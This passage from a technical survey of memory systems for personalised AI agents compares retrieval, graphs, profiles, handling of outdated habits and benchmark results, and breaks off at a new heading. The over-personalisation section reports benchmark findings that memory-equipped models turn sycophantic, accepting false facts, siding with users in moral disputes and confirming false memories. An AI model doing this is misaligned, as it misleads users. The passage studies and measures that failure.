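| Archetype | Translates reports from foreign offices and prefers plain English | What to do with a report unlike the earlier ones |

An agent with only the overall rate of 7% would probably stay silent, while one with only the Friday pattern might offer to translate the news. The past episode shows that today's document resembles one the worker translated a week ago, so an offer makes sense. The archetype would help if the next report came in Spanish.

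But all three records come from the same two events, so a model could wrongly count them as three separate signs of a habit. Adding "based on 2 events" to each record would reduce that risk.

### Longer prompts, extra calls and better models

Researchers usually test a combination with an ablation, which means removing one part and measuring how much the score falls. But removing a part can also shorten the prompt or save a model call. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval, and their results on LongMemEval-S show how large such effects can be:

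- HippoRAG 2 rose from 68.2% to 78.2% when it retrieved ten entries instead of five.
- Plain retrieval rose from 77.6% to 81.4% when the model could check the first results and search again.
- That two-round search scored only 72.2% with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B instead of Qwen3.6-27B.

A combined system's gain of three or four points may therefore come from something other than the combination. More text doesn't always help, though. *PGMem* (2026), which links a graph of the user's traits to their memories, found that additional memories beyond a compact amount "only introduce noise".

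### Specific behaviours and a summary of preferences

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemWeaver*, combine individual past behaviours with a written summary of what the user likes. A behaviour here is a text, such as a product review or a headline the user wrote. The first layer works in three steps:

1. Turn each behaviour into an embedding and sort the embeddings into five clusters.
2. Link each behaviour to its neighbours in time and to the others in its cluster.
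3. For each new task, follow these links for up to ten steps and put the behaviours along the way into the prompt.

At each step, the program picks the next behaviour at random, with a probability proportional to

score = cos(q, v)^1.5 × e^(−0.01 × age) × e^(−0.02 × gap)

Here q and v are the embeddings of the task and the candidate, age is how long ago the candidate occurred, and gap is its distance in the sequence from the current behaviour. The links in time could lead from the worker's translation to the email they sent next, which a similarity search might miss.

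For the second layer, the program divides the history into phases wherever the similarity between consecutive behaviours suddenly drops. A model then summarises each phase and merges the summaries into a profile of at most 300 words.

Yu and colleagues tested MemWeaver on six tasks from LaMP. It did best on all of them, ahead of plain retrieval, Mem0 and CFRAG, which also uses the histories of similar users. Its average error in predicting product ratings was 0.28 stars, compared with 0.33 for both Mem0 and CFRAG. The table shows the results of removing each layer, with plain retrieval for comparison. The headline score measures word overlap with the headline the user wrote.

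| Memory | Citations, accuracy | Film tags, accuracy | Product ratings, error | Headlines, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 37.7% | 0.52 | 13.3 |
| Summary only | 64.0% | 45.7% | 0.64 | 10.7 |
| Behaviours only | 64.2% | 45.3% | 0.30 | 16.5 |
| Both | 67.3% | 46.3% | 0.28 | 17.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 65.0% | 39.3% | 0.34 | 16.4 |

With only the summary, the model was worse at predicting ratings and writing headlines than it was with no history. Agents that rely on archetypes alone could have the same problem. A few of someone's old reviews would show how many stars they give a product that mildly disappoints them, but a description of their taste may not.

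Adding the summary to the behaviours improved the results on all six tasks, by 0.7 points on headlines and 3.2 on citations. The model was the same throughout, and each score is an average of five runs. But the summary also lengthened the prompt. Yu and colleagues capped prompts at 3,000 tokens but reported no comparison at equal length, so adding a few more behaviours instead might have helped as much.

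### Topics, rare words and a user profile

*O-Mem* (2025), from a team at the phone maker OPPO, does control for length. For each message, a model extracts a topic, an event and any attribute of the user, such as a hobby. The system then keeps three kinds of record:

- A topic index lists the messages on each topic.
- A word index lists the messages that contain each word.
- A profile holds the user's attributes and events. The program links each attribute to its nearest neighbour, and a model tidies each linked group, so that ten mentions of one hobby don't become ten entries.

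When the user writes a new message, the software runs three searches at once: for past messages on the closest topics, for past messages that share the new message's rarest word, and for the closest attributes and events. A single model call then produces the answer.

O-Mem's F1 on LoCoMo was 51.7, ahead of 48.7 for LangMem, the best of the four other memory systems tested with GPT-4.1. On PersonaMem it chose the right reply 63.0% of the time, against 59.4% for A-Mem. The team then added the parts one at a time on LoCoMo, and repeated the test with 1,500 tokens for every version:

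| Parts | F1, original length | F1, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Topic index | 44.0 (1,300 tokens) | 46.1 |
| Topic and word indexes | 49.6 (1,400 tokens) | 50.1 |
| Both indexes and profile | 51.7 (1,500 tokens) | 51.7 |

Combining the parts appears to add 7.6 points, but it adds only 5.6 when text length is held equal, so about a quarter of the apparent gain came from more text. Of the 5.6 points, the word index accounts for 4.0 and the profile for 1.6. Most of the benefit therefore comes from searching the original messages in two ways, as in retrieval systems that add keyword matching to embeddings. The team ran each test only once, so the profile's share could partly be chance.

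Plain retrieval of the raw messages scored 50.3, only 1.4 points below the full system, but used 2,600 tokens. On this test, combining the methods mainly reduces the number of tokens used.

The profile looks more useful on 50 research questions from 25 real users. Removing the attributes lowered the score for matching the user's needs from 44.5 to 42.1, even though the retrieved text grew from about 6,500 characters to 28,600. The full system may have scored higher because its prompt was shorter and less cluttered, but extra prompt length can't explain the difference.

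### Storing each experience twice

*CreaMem* (Sun, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest ablation. Its system stores most experiences both as a dated event and as a trait, a general statement about the user. A model first decides which parts of the user's life a message concerns, then writes the event to an episode store and the trait to a store for life, work or interests. A separate short profile holds facts that apply to every part of the user's life.

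For each question, the model chooses which stores to search and writes three to six keywords. The software searches by keyword and by embedding, taking the same number of candidates from each chosen store. It then merges the two rankings and, on LoCoMo, puts the top 20 entries into the prompt.

With GPT-4o-mini, CreaMem answered 54.6% of LoCoMo questions correctly. The strongest of 11 alternatives, HippoRAG 2, scored 45.6% in the main results and 47.7% in the appendix. On LongMemEval-S, CreaMem scored 66.4% and the next best system, MemGAS, scored 60.2%. CreaMem also did better on both tests than giving the model the full history. However, GPT-4o-mini scored only 33.4% on LoCoMo with the full history, while newer models have scored above 80%. CreaMem's lead over the full history may therefore be due more to GPT-4o-mini's difficulty using that history than to the quality of CreaMem's memory.

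In the appendix, CreaMem leads HippoRAG 2 by seven points, and about two-thirds of that lead comes from questions about time. CreaMem converts phrases such as "last weekend" to calendar dates when it stores an event, which may explain part of its lead.

The ablation rules out that explanation by giving every version the same stored entries. Each version put 20 entries into the prompt and was limited to one search. With Gemini 3, the full system scored 75.1%. The episode store alone scored 9.2 points lower, even though its longer entries used 42% more tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system scored 53.2%, the episode store alone 44.0%, and the trait-only versions between 40.3% and 41.4%. Neither more text nor a better model can explain these gains.

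The advantage over the episode store was largest on questions about time, at more than 11 points, which is puzzling because the trait entries have no timestamp field. Perhaps irrelevant detail in the long event entries led the model to wrong answers, or some trait entries included dates in their text.

Dividing the traits by part of life mattered much less. With Gemini 3, three trait stores scored 2.3 points higher than one. When Sun, Que and colleagues deliberately sent 40% of work entries to the interests store, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Letting a model decide how many entries to take from each store required an extra 0.69 model calls per question and added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

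The stored traits can overstate a user's habits. In an example from Sun, Que and colleagues, the user mentions one family hike, and the system stores that the user "spends weekends on family outdoor activities". It also stores the dated event, so an agent could notice that the evidence is a single hike, but only if the search returns both.

Storing two versions doesn't recover everything that extraction loses. CreaMem failed a question about a games tournament because it had stored the tournament and the name of the game separately and retrieved only the tournament. SeCom, which keeps stretches of the original conversation, answered it correctly.

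### Separate stores on the user's device

Zhou and colleagues designed HGP partly for phones and other personal devices, where calling a large model for every new record would be slow. A small classifier decides in about five milliseconds whether each record is an event, a lasting fact or a rule of behaviour. If its confidence is below a threshold, a large model decides instead, and the classifier later learns from that answer. The threshold starts at 0.90 and gradually falls to a minimum of 0.50. This design reduced calls to the large model from 2,400 to 807.

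Zhou and colleagues store events in a graph that links them by time and context, facts as triples, and rules in a tree of conditions and actions. A fourth store tracks unfinished tasks, such as taking medicine before dinner, but they illustrate it with one example and don't measure its effect.

HGP scored 65.1% on LoCoMo, and HippoRAG 2 scored 62.1%. On PAL-Set, HGP scored 35.6 for choosing a suitable response, compared with 29.2 for HippoRAG 2 and 25.0 for a prompt containing the activity logs. Most of HGP's gain over a single flat store came from sorting the records rather than linking them, as the earlier comparison of storage methods showed.

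Removing one store at a time lowered the score to 25.7 without facts, 28.8 without events and 33.1 without rules. The score without facts was about the same as with one flat store. Rules are the closest of the three to habits, yet removing them lowered the score least. Zhou and colleagues don't report a comparison using equal amounts of text, so searching several stores may have helped simply because it returned more entries than searching one.

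The claim that the system runs on the device applies only to sorting and searching. In the experiments, DeepSeek's model extracted the memories and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, so neither step ran on a phone.

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) combines semantic retrieval and a graph more directly. Across four models, the combination won or tied against either part alone in 80% to 92% of comparisons. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often the combination was better.

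### Adding the original history back

He and colleagues tested a simpler combination that works with existing systems. They searched the original history alongside the memory, then ranked both sets of results together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B:

| System | LongMemEval-S, memory alone | With original history | PersonaMem-v2, memory alone | With original history |
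|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| MemoryOS | 73.4 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Mem-T | 75.0 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 49.0 |

All three systems improved on both tests when the methods were combined. But two-round retrieval from the original history, with no built memory, scored 81.4% and 48.7%. The combination beat it in four of the six cases, and by more than two points only for MemoryOS on PersonaMem-v2. The published scores also don't separate the effect of the original wording from that of a longer prompt.

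Retrieval alone is a hard baseline for any combination to beat. He et al. adjusted most systems to give the model roughly similar shares of their stored text, then tested all 11 with three models on three benchmarks. Only nine of the 99 results beat two-round retrieval. None of those nine was on LongMemEval-S, where a search can directly find the answers to many questions. A developer who already stores the original events should therefore check that a second memory improves results before paying to build it.

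### Adding a frequency

O-Mem could supply frequencies with little extra work. Its topic index already lists every message about translation, so a program could count them and read their dates. O-Mem currently counts how many messages contain each word, but only to find the rarest word, which favours unusual events over routine ones.

HGP gives each fact a confidence score that measures how clearly one message supports it, not how often the user does something. Under its instructions, a direct statement such as "I like basketball" scores at least 0.90, while "I went to play basketball yesterday" scores between 0.50 and 0.69. If a user plays every week but never says they like basketball, that fact could therefore keep a low score.

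Adding frequency counts to retrieved events might be worthwhile, because in the test by Tang and colleagues the graph was better at predicting the kind of help and retrieval was better at predicting the request. A sentence of counts takes perhaps 30 tokens, about as many as one logged event, so researchers could replace one of the five retrieved events with it without changing the model, the prompt length or the number of calls. If the agent then predicted the kind of help as well as it did with the graph, and the request as well as it did with retrieval, the gain would have to come from the combination.

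## What happens when a habit changes?

After a user drops a habit, all three kinds of memory keep describing it for a while. Semantic retrieval returns old events that resemble the current one, a frequency in a knowledge graph falls only as new events accumulate, and an archetype from behaviour clustering stays the same until the software rebuilds it. Marking outdated entries and keeping them out of the prompt has the best test results of any remedy, but researchers designed this method for facts, and it suits habits less well.

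### Old events and old descriptions

Suppose the invented worker becomes a better programmer and stops asking for help in the code editor. The log now holds 20 older editor events, 12 of which include a request for help, and 20 newer ones with no requests. Work on invoice_parser.py produces much the same embedding whether or not the worker needs help, so the old events still match just as well. An agent that retrieved five of the 40 events at random would get at least one old request 85% of the time.

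Printing dates beside the events would help, but a model may still act on the wrong event. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. The retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

An archetype such as "debugs invoice scripts with an assistant's help" doesn't change when the worker's habits do. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured how such outdated conclusions affect accuracy. When researchers corrected a fact but left an old conclusion drawn from it in memory, the agent answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text didn't cause the lower accuracy.

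Frequent rebuilding has its own risks. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced background passes this year that review and rewrite an agent's memories between sessions. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang had a model repeatedly rewrite its notes on correct solutions to puzzles. GPT-5.4 then failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without any memory. An agent that kept selected original records did at least as well as every system that rewrote them. The test involved puzzles rather than habits, but the result suggests rebuilding archetypes from the event log instead of editing the old descriptions.

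### How slowly a rate falls

When the worker stops asking, the all-time rate in the editor is 12/20, or 0.60. After 20 more events it is still 12/40, or 0.30, although the true rate is now zero. Tang and colleagues' frequency graph would lag like this because their formulas count every past event equally.

A program can give recent events more weight:

rate = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 0.5^(nᵢ/10)

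Here xᵢ is 1 if event i ended in a request and 0 otherwise, and nᵢ is the number of editor events since then. An event's weight therefore halves every ten events. After 20 new events, each old event has a quarter of its former weight, so the old events together carry one-fifth of the total weight. If the past requests were evenly spread, the rate is 0.60 × 1/5, or 0.12.

| Editor events since the change | All-time rate | Weighted rate |
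|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The all-time rate changes even more slowly when the history is longer. If 120 of 200 earlier events included a request, the all-time rate would still be 0.55 after 20 more events without one, while the weighted rate would be about 0.15.

Giving older events less weight makes the estimate noisier. With this half-life, even a log of thousands of events gives an estimate no steadier than one from about 29 equally weighted events. For a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,000 equally weighted events. Bursts of requests would widen both margins.

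### A changed habit or a holiday?

A holiday barely affects a rate, because the worker doesn't open the editor and nothing is counted. A fortnight spent writing documentation is harder to handle, because the worker might open the editor 20 times without needing help, and the log would look the same as if the habit had ended.

The agent can notice the change quickly. If the true rate were still 60% and events were independent, five in a row without a request would occur only 1% of the time. Real requests come in bursts, so quiet stretches are more common than that. But the agent can't work out from those events whether the change will last.

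Giving the model both figures, such as "12 of 20 earlier editor events, 0 of the last 20", would take only a few tokens. The system could also wait before updating the profile. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) describes a memory that holds unresolved interpretations of a user's behaviour in a buffer that the model doing the task never reads. A trained manager decides when to accept, postpone or revise them. During the fortnight of documentation, the buffer could hold "no longer needs coding help" while the system kept using the old habit. But if the habit had ended, the worker would get unwanted offers of coding help for longer.

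### Edges with start and end dates

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact graph in which every edge can carry four dates. Two record when the fact was true, and the other two record when the system stored it and when it marked it as outdated. An engine called Graphiti maintains the graph.

Suppose Dana has sent the worker the sales sheet since January. On Wednesday 3 June, the worker mentions that Priya took over on Monday. A language model compares the new edge with similar existing ones and finds the contradiction. Graphiti then sets the end date of the old edge to the start date of the new one:

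| Edge | True from | True until | Stored on | Marked outdated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana sends the sales sheet | 5 January | 1 June | 9 January | 3 June |
| Priya sends the sales sheet | 1 June | | 3 June | |

The agent can now work out who sends the sheet today and who sent it in March. A developer can also see why the agent still gave Dana as the sender on 2 June.

This works when something contradicts the old fact. If a worker just stops asking for help, no new message contradicts "asks for coding help", so that edge would stay open. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) lists this as a gap in Graphiti, where facts remain until something explicitly replaces them. Adding rules for how long different kinds of memory stay relevant raised the pass rate on 75 tests of replaced preferences from 40% to 61%.

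Rasmussen and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 18.5% on LongMemEval and 90% less delay than their baselines, but these figures are for the whole system. *post-graph-rag* (2026) measures the effect of dates alone in a similar graph. Passing the dates to the answering model added 38.4 points on LongMemEval's questions about time and 16.3 points on its questions about updated facts.

The dates help only if the search uses them. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti marked outdated edges correctly, but its default search still returned them. That search scored 0.347 on finding current facts. Ranking valid edges first raised the score to 0.833, and excluding outdated edges gave the same score.

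### When it was said and when it was true

People often talk about the past or the future. Su and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions on 28 May a trip that takes place on 29 May. If the worker says in June that they stopped needing help with the parser in April, the agent should date the change to April. Su and colleagues' system, Temporal Semantic Memory, keeps track of this in three steps:

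1. It stores each fact in a graph with the time when it was true.
2. It divides the graph by month and clusters the people and things in each month. A model then writes a summary of each cluster and a description of the user.
3. When a question arrives, software works out which period it refers to. It drops summaries from other months and moves up messages linked to facts that were true in that period.

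Each description is in effect an archetype labelled with a month, so June's doesn't overwrite April's. A description could still blur a change that happens mid-month.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 74.8% of LongMemEval questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for A-Mem, the next best, and 56.8% when the model was given the full history. Its lead over Zep and the full history was smaller on the 78 questions about updated facts, where it got 63 right and they each got 60.

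Removing the time-based filtering and ranking lowered the overall score by 2.0 points and the score on questions about time by 6.0. The system answered only one fewer question about updated facts correctly. Most of the 12-point lead over A-Mem must therefore come from other parts of the system. The distinction also matters less for an event log, because the software records each event as it happens.

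### Retiring contradicted entries

In August 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a memory that retires entries once new evidence contradicts them. Each entry has a key, such as "language for reports", and a value, such as "English". The system counts the later observations that support the value (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

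q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent observations and fewer than 34% of them agree with the entry. Retired entries move to an archive that the search ignores, and they can return if later evidence supports them.

The main test used no language model. A simple program chose a tool for each task, guided by whatever its memory returned. There were 50 runs of 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. In the third phase, the tool that had worked before stopped working. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with real files and ran a third version with changed user preferences. The table shows success rates during the reversal:

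| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only (keeps every entry in use) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Retires contradicted entries | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the program kept choosing the tool that had worked before the reversal. With memory that retired entries, the program failed about two tasks in 40, mostly just after the reversal. Wiping the whole memory after a failure scored 0.796 on the simulated tools.

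The size of the effect depends on the design, in which the program followed old entries without question and the reversal was complete. Over all four phases, retiring entries was only 16.7 points better than append-only memory, which keeps everything. This implies that append-only memory was slightly ahead in the other three phases combined. With changed preferences, the success rate over all phases was no different from the rate without memory, since the newest session already contained the right answer.

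Language models can also make the mistake of trusting outdated memories. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 28.8% of attempts at a navigation task without any memory, but in only 14.4% when it trusted an outdated memory of the surroundings.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues found that retiring entries raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on questions about changed facts from 58.3% to 89.0%. Keeping only the newest value for each key did equally well. On a much longer version of the test, the system that retired entries scored zero, while append-only memory scored 35%.

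These rules suit habits poorly because even a current habit has many exceptions. If the entry is "wants help in the editor", the worker's first 20 events give 12 supporting observations and 8 conflicting ones, so q is 13/22, or 0.59. q would fall below 0.3 only after 22 more events without a request, which is as slow as the all-time rate. The rule about recent observations is faster but unreliable. If it used only three events, a worker who still wanted help 60% of the time would fail the check 35% of the time by chance. For a habit, it would be better to store the rate as the value and replace it when the rate changes.

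### Retiring too much or too little

The system also has to decide which entries a change affects. *TASK Memory* (2026) found that matching entries by subject alone wrongly retired 47% of memories in a collection about one subject. This is a serious problem for personal memory, where nearly every entry is about the same user. When a model also judged whether two entries conflicted, accuracy on revised facts rose from 33% to 79%, close to the 86% reached with perfect matching.

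Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, also found that a model's judgement helps. On 385 deliberately difficult cases, three systems that applied fixed rules passed 63% to 68%. Two in which a model planned each change passed about 92% and 93%, but took about 2.3 seconds per case instead of a fraction of a second.

Overwriting is simpler than retiring, but it destroys the history. In *PACMI* (2026), a system in which a model rewrote the memory in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier values, while systems that kept the old entries got nearly all of them right. Many agents have the opposite problem of keeping outdated values. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored memories of Hermes, a publicly available agent, and found that outdated values remained after 27% to 47% of revisions.

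### Memora and its penalty for outdated memories

Most memory tests give full marks to an answer that contains the right information, even if it also relies on something outdated. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark released in April that penalises reliance on outdated information. It is unrelated to the memory system of the same name. Its ten invented users hold conversations over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes to what the agent should remember, and 37% of those changes are updates or deletions.

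The score for each question is

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

P is the share of required information that the answer includes, and A is the share of outdated information that it avoids. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of required and outdated items. Suppose a good film recommendation should reflect three current preferences and avoid two old ones. An answer that reflects all three but also uses one old preference has P = 1, A = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, so it scores 0.8.

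Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. They also gave four models as much of the raw history as would fit in the context window. These are the averages out of 100, without step-by-step reasoning for the four models:

| | Remembering, week | Remembering, quarter | Recommending, week | Recommending, quarter | Reasoning, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
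| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 11.0 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 25.1 | 62.6 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1 | 19.2 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 1.0 |
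| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 | 17.3 | 45.1 | 52.6 | 4.0 |

Memory systems relied more on outdated information as histories grew. With a week of history, the penalty for this removed about an eighth of the marks they earned for correct information. With three months, it removed more than a quarter. The penalty shrank for models without a memory system, but only because most of the history, including old preferences, no longer fitted in the context window.

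The main cause of failure depended on the task. Uddin and colleagues read 25 failed recommendations from the memory system that was best at recommending, and found that 16 used an outdated preference. Failures at remembering and reasoning came mostly from incomplete retrieval.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *When Memory Spans Months*, from Genies, where three of the Memora researchers worked, reports a later check with one of the ten users. At the quarterly length, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 22 and 25 on remembering and between 64 and 73 on recommending. The recommending scores may be an improvement, but one user is too few to tell.

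### Fifteen months of changing routines

*DynamicMem* tests habits more directly. It simulates 15 months of activity in 16 applications for ten users, with about 1,770 events per user. Habits appear, shift and disappear for a reason. For example, a user might start morning runs when training for a marathon and stop after the race. At the end of each quarter, the agent has to describe the user's current habits, possessions and preferences from the logs so far.

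A-Mem was the best at retaining unchanged habits by the end, probably because each repetition added another linked note, but it was the worst at keeping up with changed preferences. Its score on changed preferences fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth. SimpleMem, which merges related memories, fell from 89% to 47%. Plain retrieval and HippoRAG 2 declined less, from 85% to 59% and from 88% to 63% respectively.

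The last two keep new statements beside old ones, as the append-only memory in the tool test did, but here they performed better than systems that merge them. This is probably because GPT-5-mini could read both versions and choose between them, while merging mixed the old preference with the new. Keeping the versions separate and marking the current one would avoid both problems. The figures are rough because the benchmark contains only 383 changes of all kinds.

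Even when the stored habit was up to date, the agent usually failed to use it unless asked about it. The five memory systems scored between 52% and 57% when a question named the routine, but only between 5% and 10% when the agent was given just a situation, such as "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured", and had to infer that it was time for the user's weekly budget review.

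## When does remembering a user fail to help, or do harm?

An agent with a memory can fail its user by never retrieving the record it needs, by retrieving the record but not acting on it, or by using a record where it doesn't belong. Researchers have found all three failures in tests. Outdated memories cause further problems. Memory also carries a privacy risk, because an outsider who deals with the agent can infer some of what it has stored from its choices alone.

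### A pollen allergy and a spring picnic

An agent that ignores a user's allergy may have lost the information, or it may have the information and fail to apply it. To tell these apart, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and action separately for the same 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. They prepared three versions of each user's history, which express the preferences at different strengths. For a pollen allergy, the versions are:

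- **Stated:** the user says that they get hay fever every spring.
- **Mentioned in passing:** the user asks for help with an email, which mentions frequent sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- **Implied:** the user describes watery eyes on windy days with blossom and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

In one session, the user then asks "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In another, the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. An LLM judge passes the picnic answer if it takes the allergy into account more than the same model's answer without memory does. In the paper's example, the agent can recall the allergy but doesn't take it into account when planning the picnic.

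The study covers 12 memory systems, which all used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, and four models that were given the full history. The table shows a selection of these. The last column is the share of recalled preferences that the agent also acted on, averaged over the three versions.

| System | Recall, stated | Recall, in passing | Recall, implied | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
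| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two-thirds |
| Semantic retrieval | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Zep | 52.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Even the best model failed to act on about a third of the preferences it could recall. Mem0 more than tripled the share that GPT-4o-mini acted on, so short facts may be easier for a weak model to apply than a long history. Feng and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's and Claude's lead to their larger context windows. But the histories average only about 30,000 tokens, which would also fit in GPT-4o's window, so model quality is a better explanation.

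The lowest scores on the action tests mean very little. Zep recalled 2.5% of the implied preferences but passed 11.7% of the action tests for them, so an answer can apparently pass even when the system doesn't remember the preference.

Feng and colleagues also examined the 722 cases in which a model using Mem0 answered a question about a preference correctly but did not act suitably on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 31% of them. Stating the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model still did not act on the preference.

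They blame the 53% on poor comprehension, because the model had the right conversation but misunderstood it. However, Mem0 normally supplies short facts rather than whole conversations. If its search missed the allergy fact when the user asked for picnic advice, retrieving that fact would have had much the same effect as stating the preference. Failed retrieval could therefore explain up to 84% of the cases.

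Ignoring a user's allergy can do more harm than ignoring their taste in films, but agents were least likely to act on health preferences. They were next least likely to act on preferences about therapy and emotions, although they recalled the emotional ones best.

### Household robots and a user's routines

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) describes MEMENTO, a test in which a simulated household robot has to apply what it knows about its user. First, the user gives full instructions, such as to bring a cup and a dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and adds that this is their dinner setup. Later, the user asks only for the dinner setup. The software always includes the right memory among the five it retrieves, so failing to fetch it can't explain a failure. The table shows how often the robot completed the whole task:

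| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The tasks with one memory cover objects with a personal meaning, such as a favourite cup, and routines, such as the dinner setup. The paper's chart shows that success barely fell for objects but fell sharply for routines with every model. The paper doesn't give these separate scores as numbers, but if success hadn't fallen at all for objects, the overall figures would imply a drop for routines of about 18 points with GPT-4o and 54 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

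When asked which of five memories a task required, GPT-4o chose correctly 98% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 94%. During the task itself, however, the models often relied on common sense instead. One user's routine for a cosy evening was to put a candle on a chair, which common sense would never suggest, and then on a table. The robot took it straight to a table. Four human volunteers with access to the same memories completed all 20 tasks they tried.

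GPT-4o's scores may be too high, because the developers removed 31 tasks that it had failed five times in a row. All four models are also old. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) later tested an agent that used camera images to navigate to the particular object a user meant. GPT-5 succeeded in 8.3% of the simplest tasks without any history, 24.4% with the raw history and 24.5% with a graph memory. When the user's routines or belongings had changed, it succeeded in 13.5% of tasks with the graph and 7.7% with the raw history.

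These scores aren't comparable with MEMENTO's, because MEMENTO gives the robot perfect perception and movement. But they show that a newer model and a graph don't by themselves solve the problem.

### Personal details where nobody wants them

A user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the agent explains it with a recipe. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this over-personalisation. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on LoCoMo's conversations, in three categories:

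- Irrelevance means bringing up the user's life when the question doesn't call for it. Some questions are bait, which means that they resemble the user's interests but aren't about them.
- Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions.
- Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or fairness. The agent may accept a false fact, take the user's side in a moral dispute or confirm something that its memory doesn't contain.

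They tested six models without memory and with four memory systems. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Type of question | No memory | Semantic retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| False facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
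| Moral disputes | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| False memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

Across all the models, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because an agent without memory can't mention a user's hobbies and so gets near-perfect scores for irrelevance. The results for false facts are stronger evidence of harm, because a model can resist a false statement with or without memory.

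Systems that summarise the user tended to do worse than plain retrieval. Mem0's results are doubtful, though, because it scored 6.1% on LoCoMo's ordinary questions in this study and 66.9% in its developers' test. Something may have gone wrong with the set-up.

Hu, Long and colleagues trace the problem partly to searches that return memories even when none is relevant. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention roughly indicates how much a model draws on each part of the prompt. A user graph or archetypes could have the same effect if the software adds them to every prompt.

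### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

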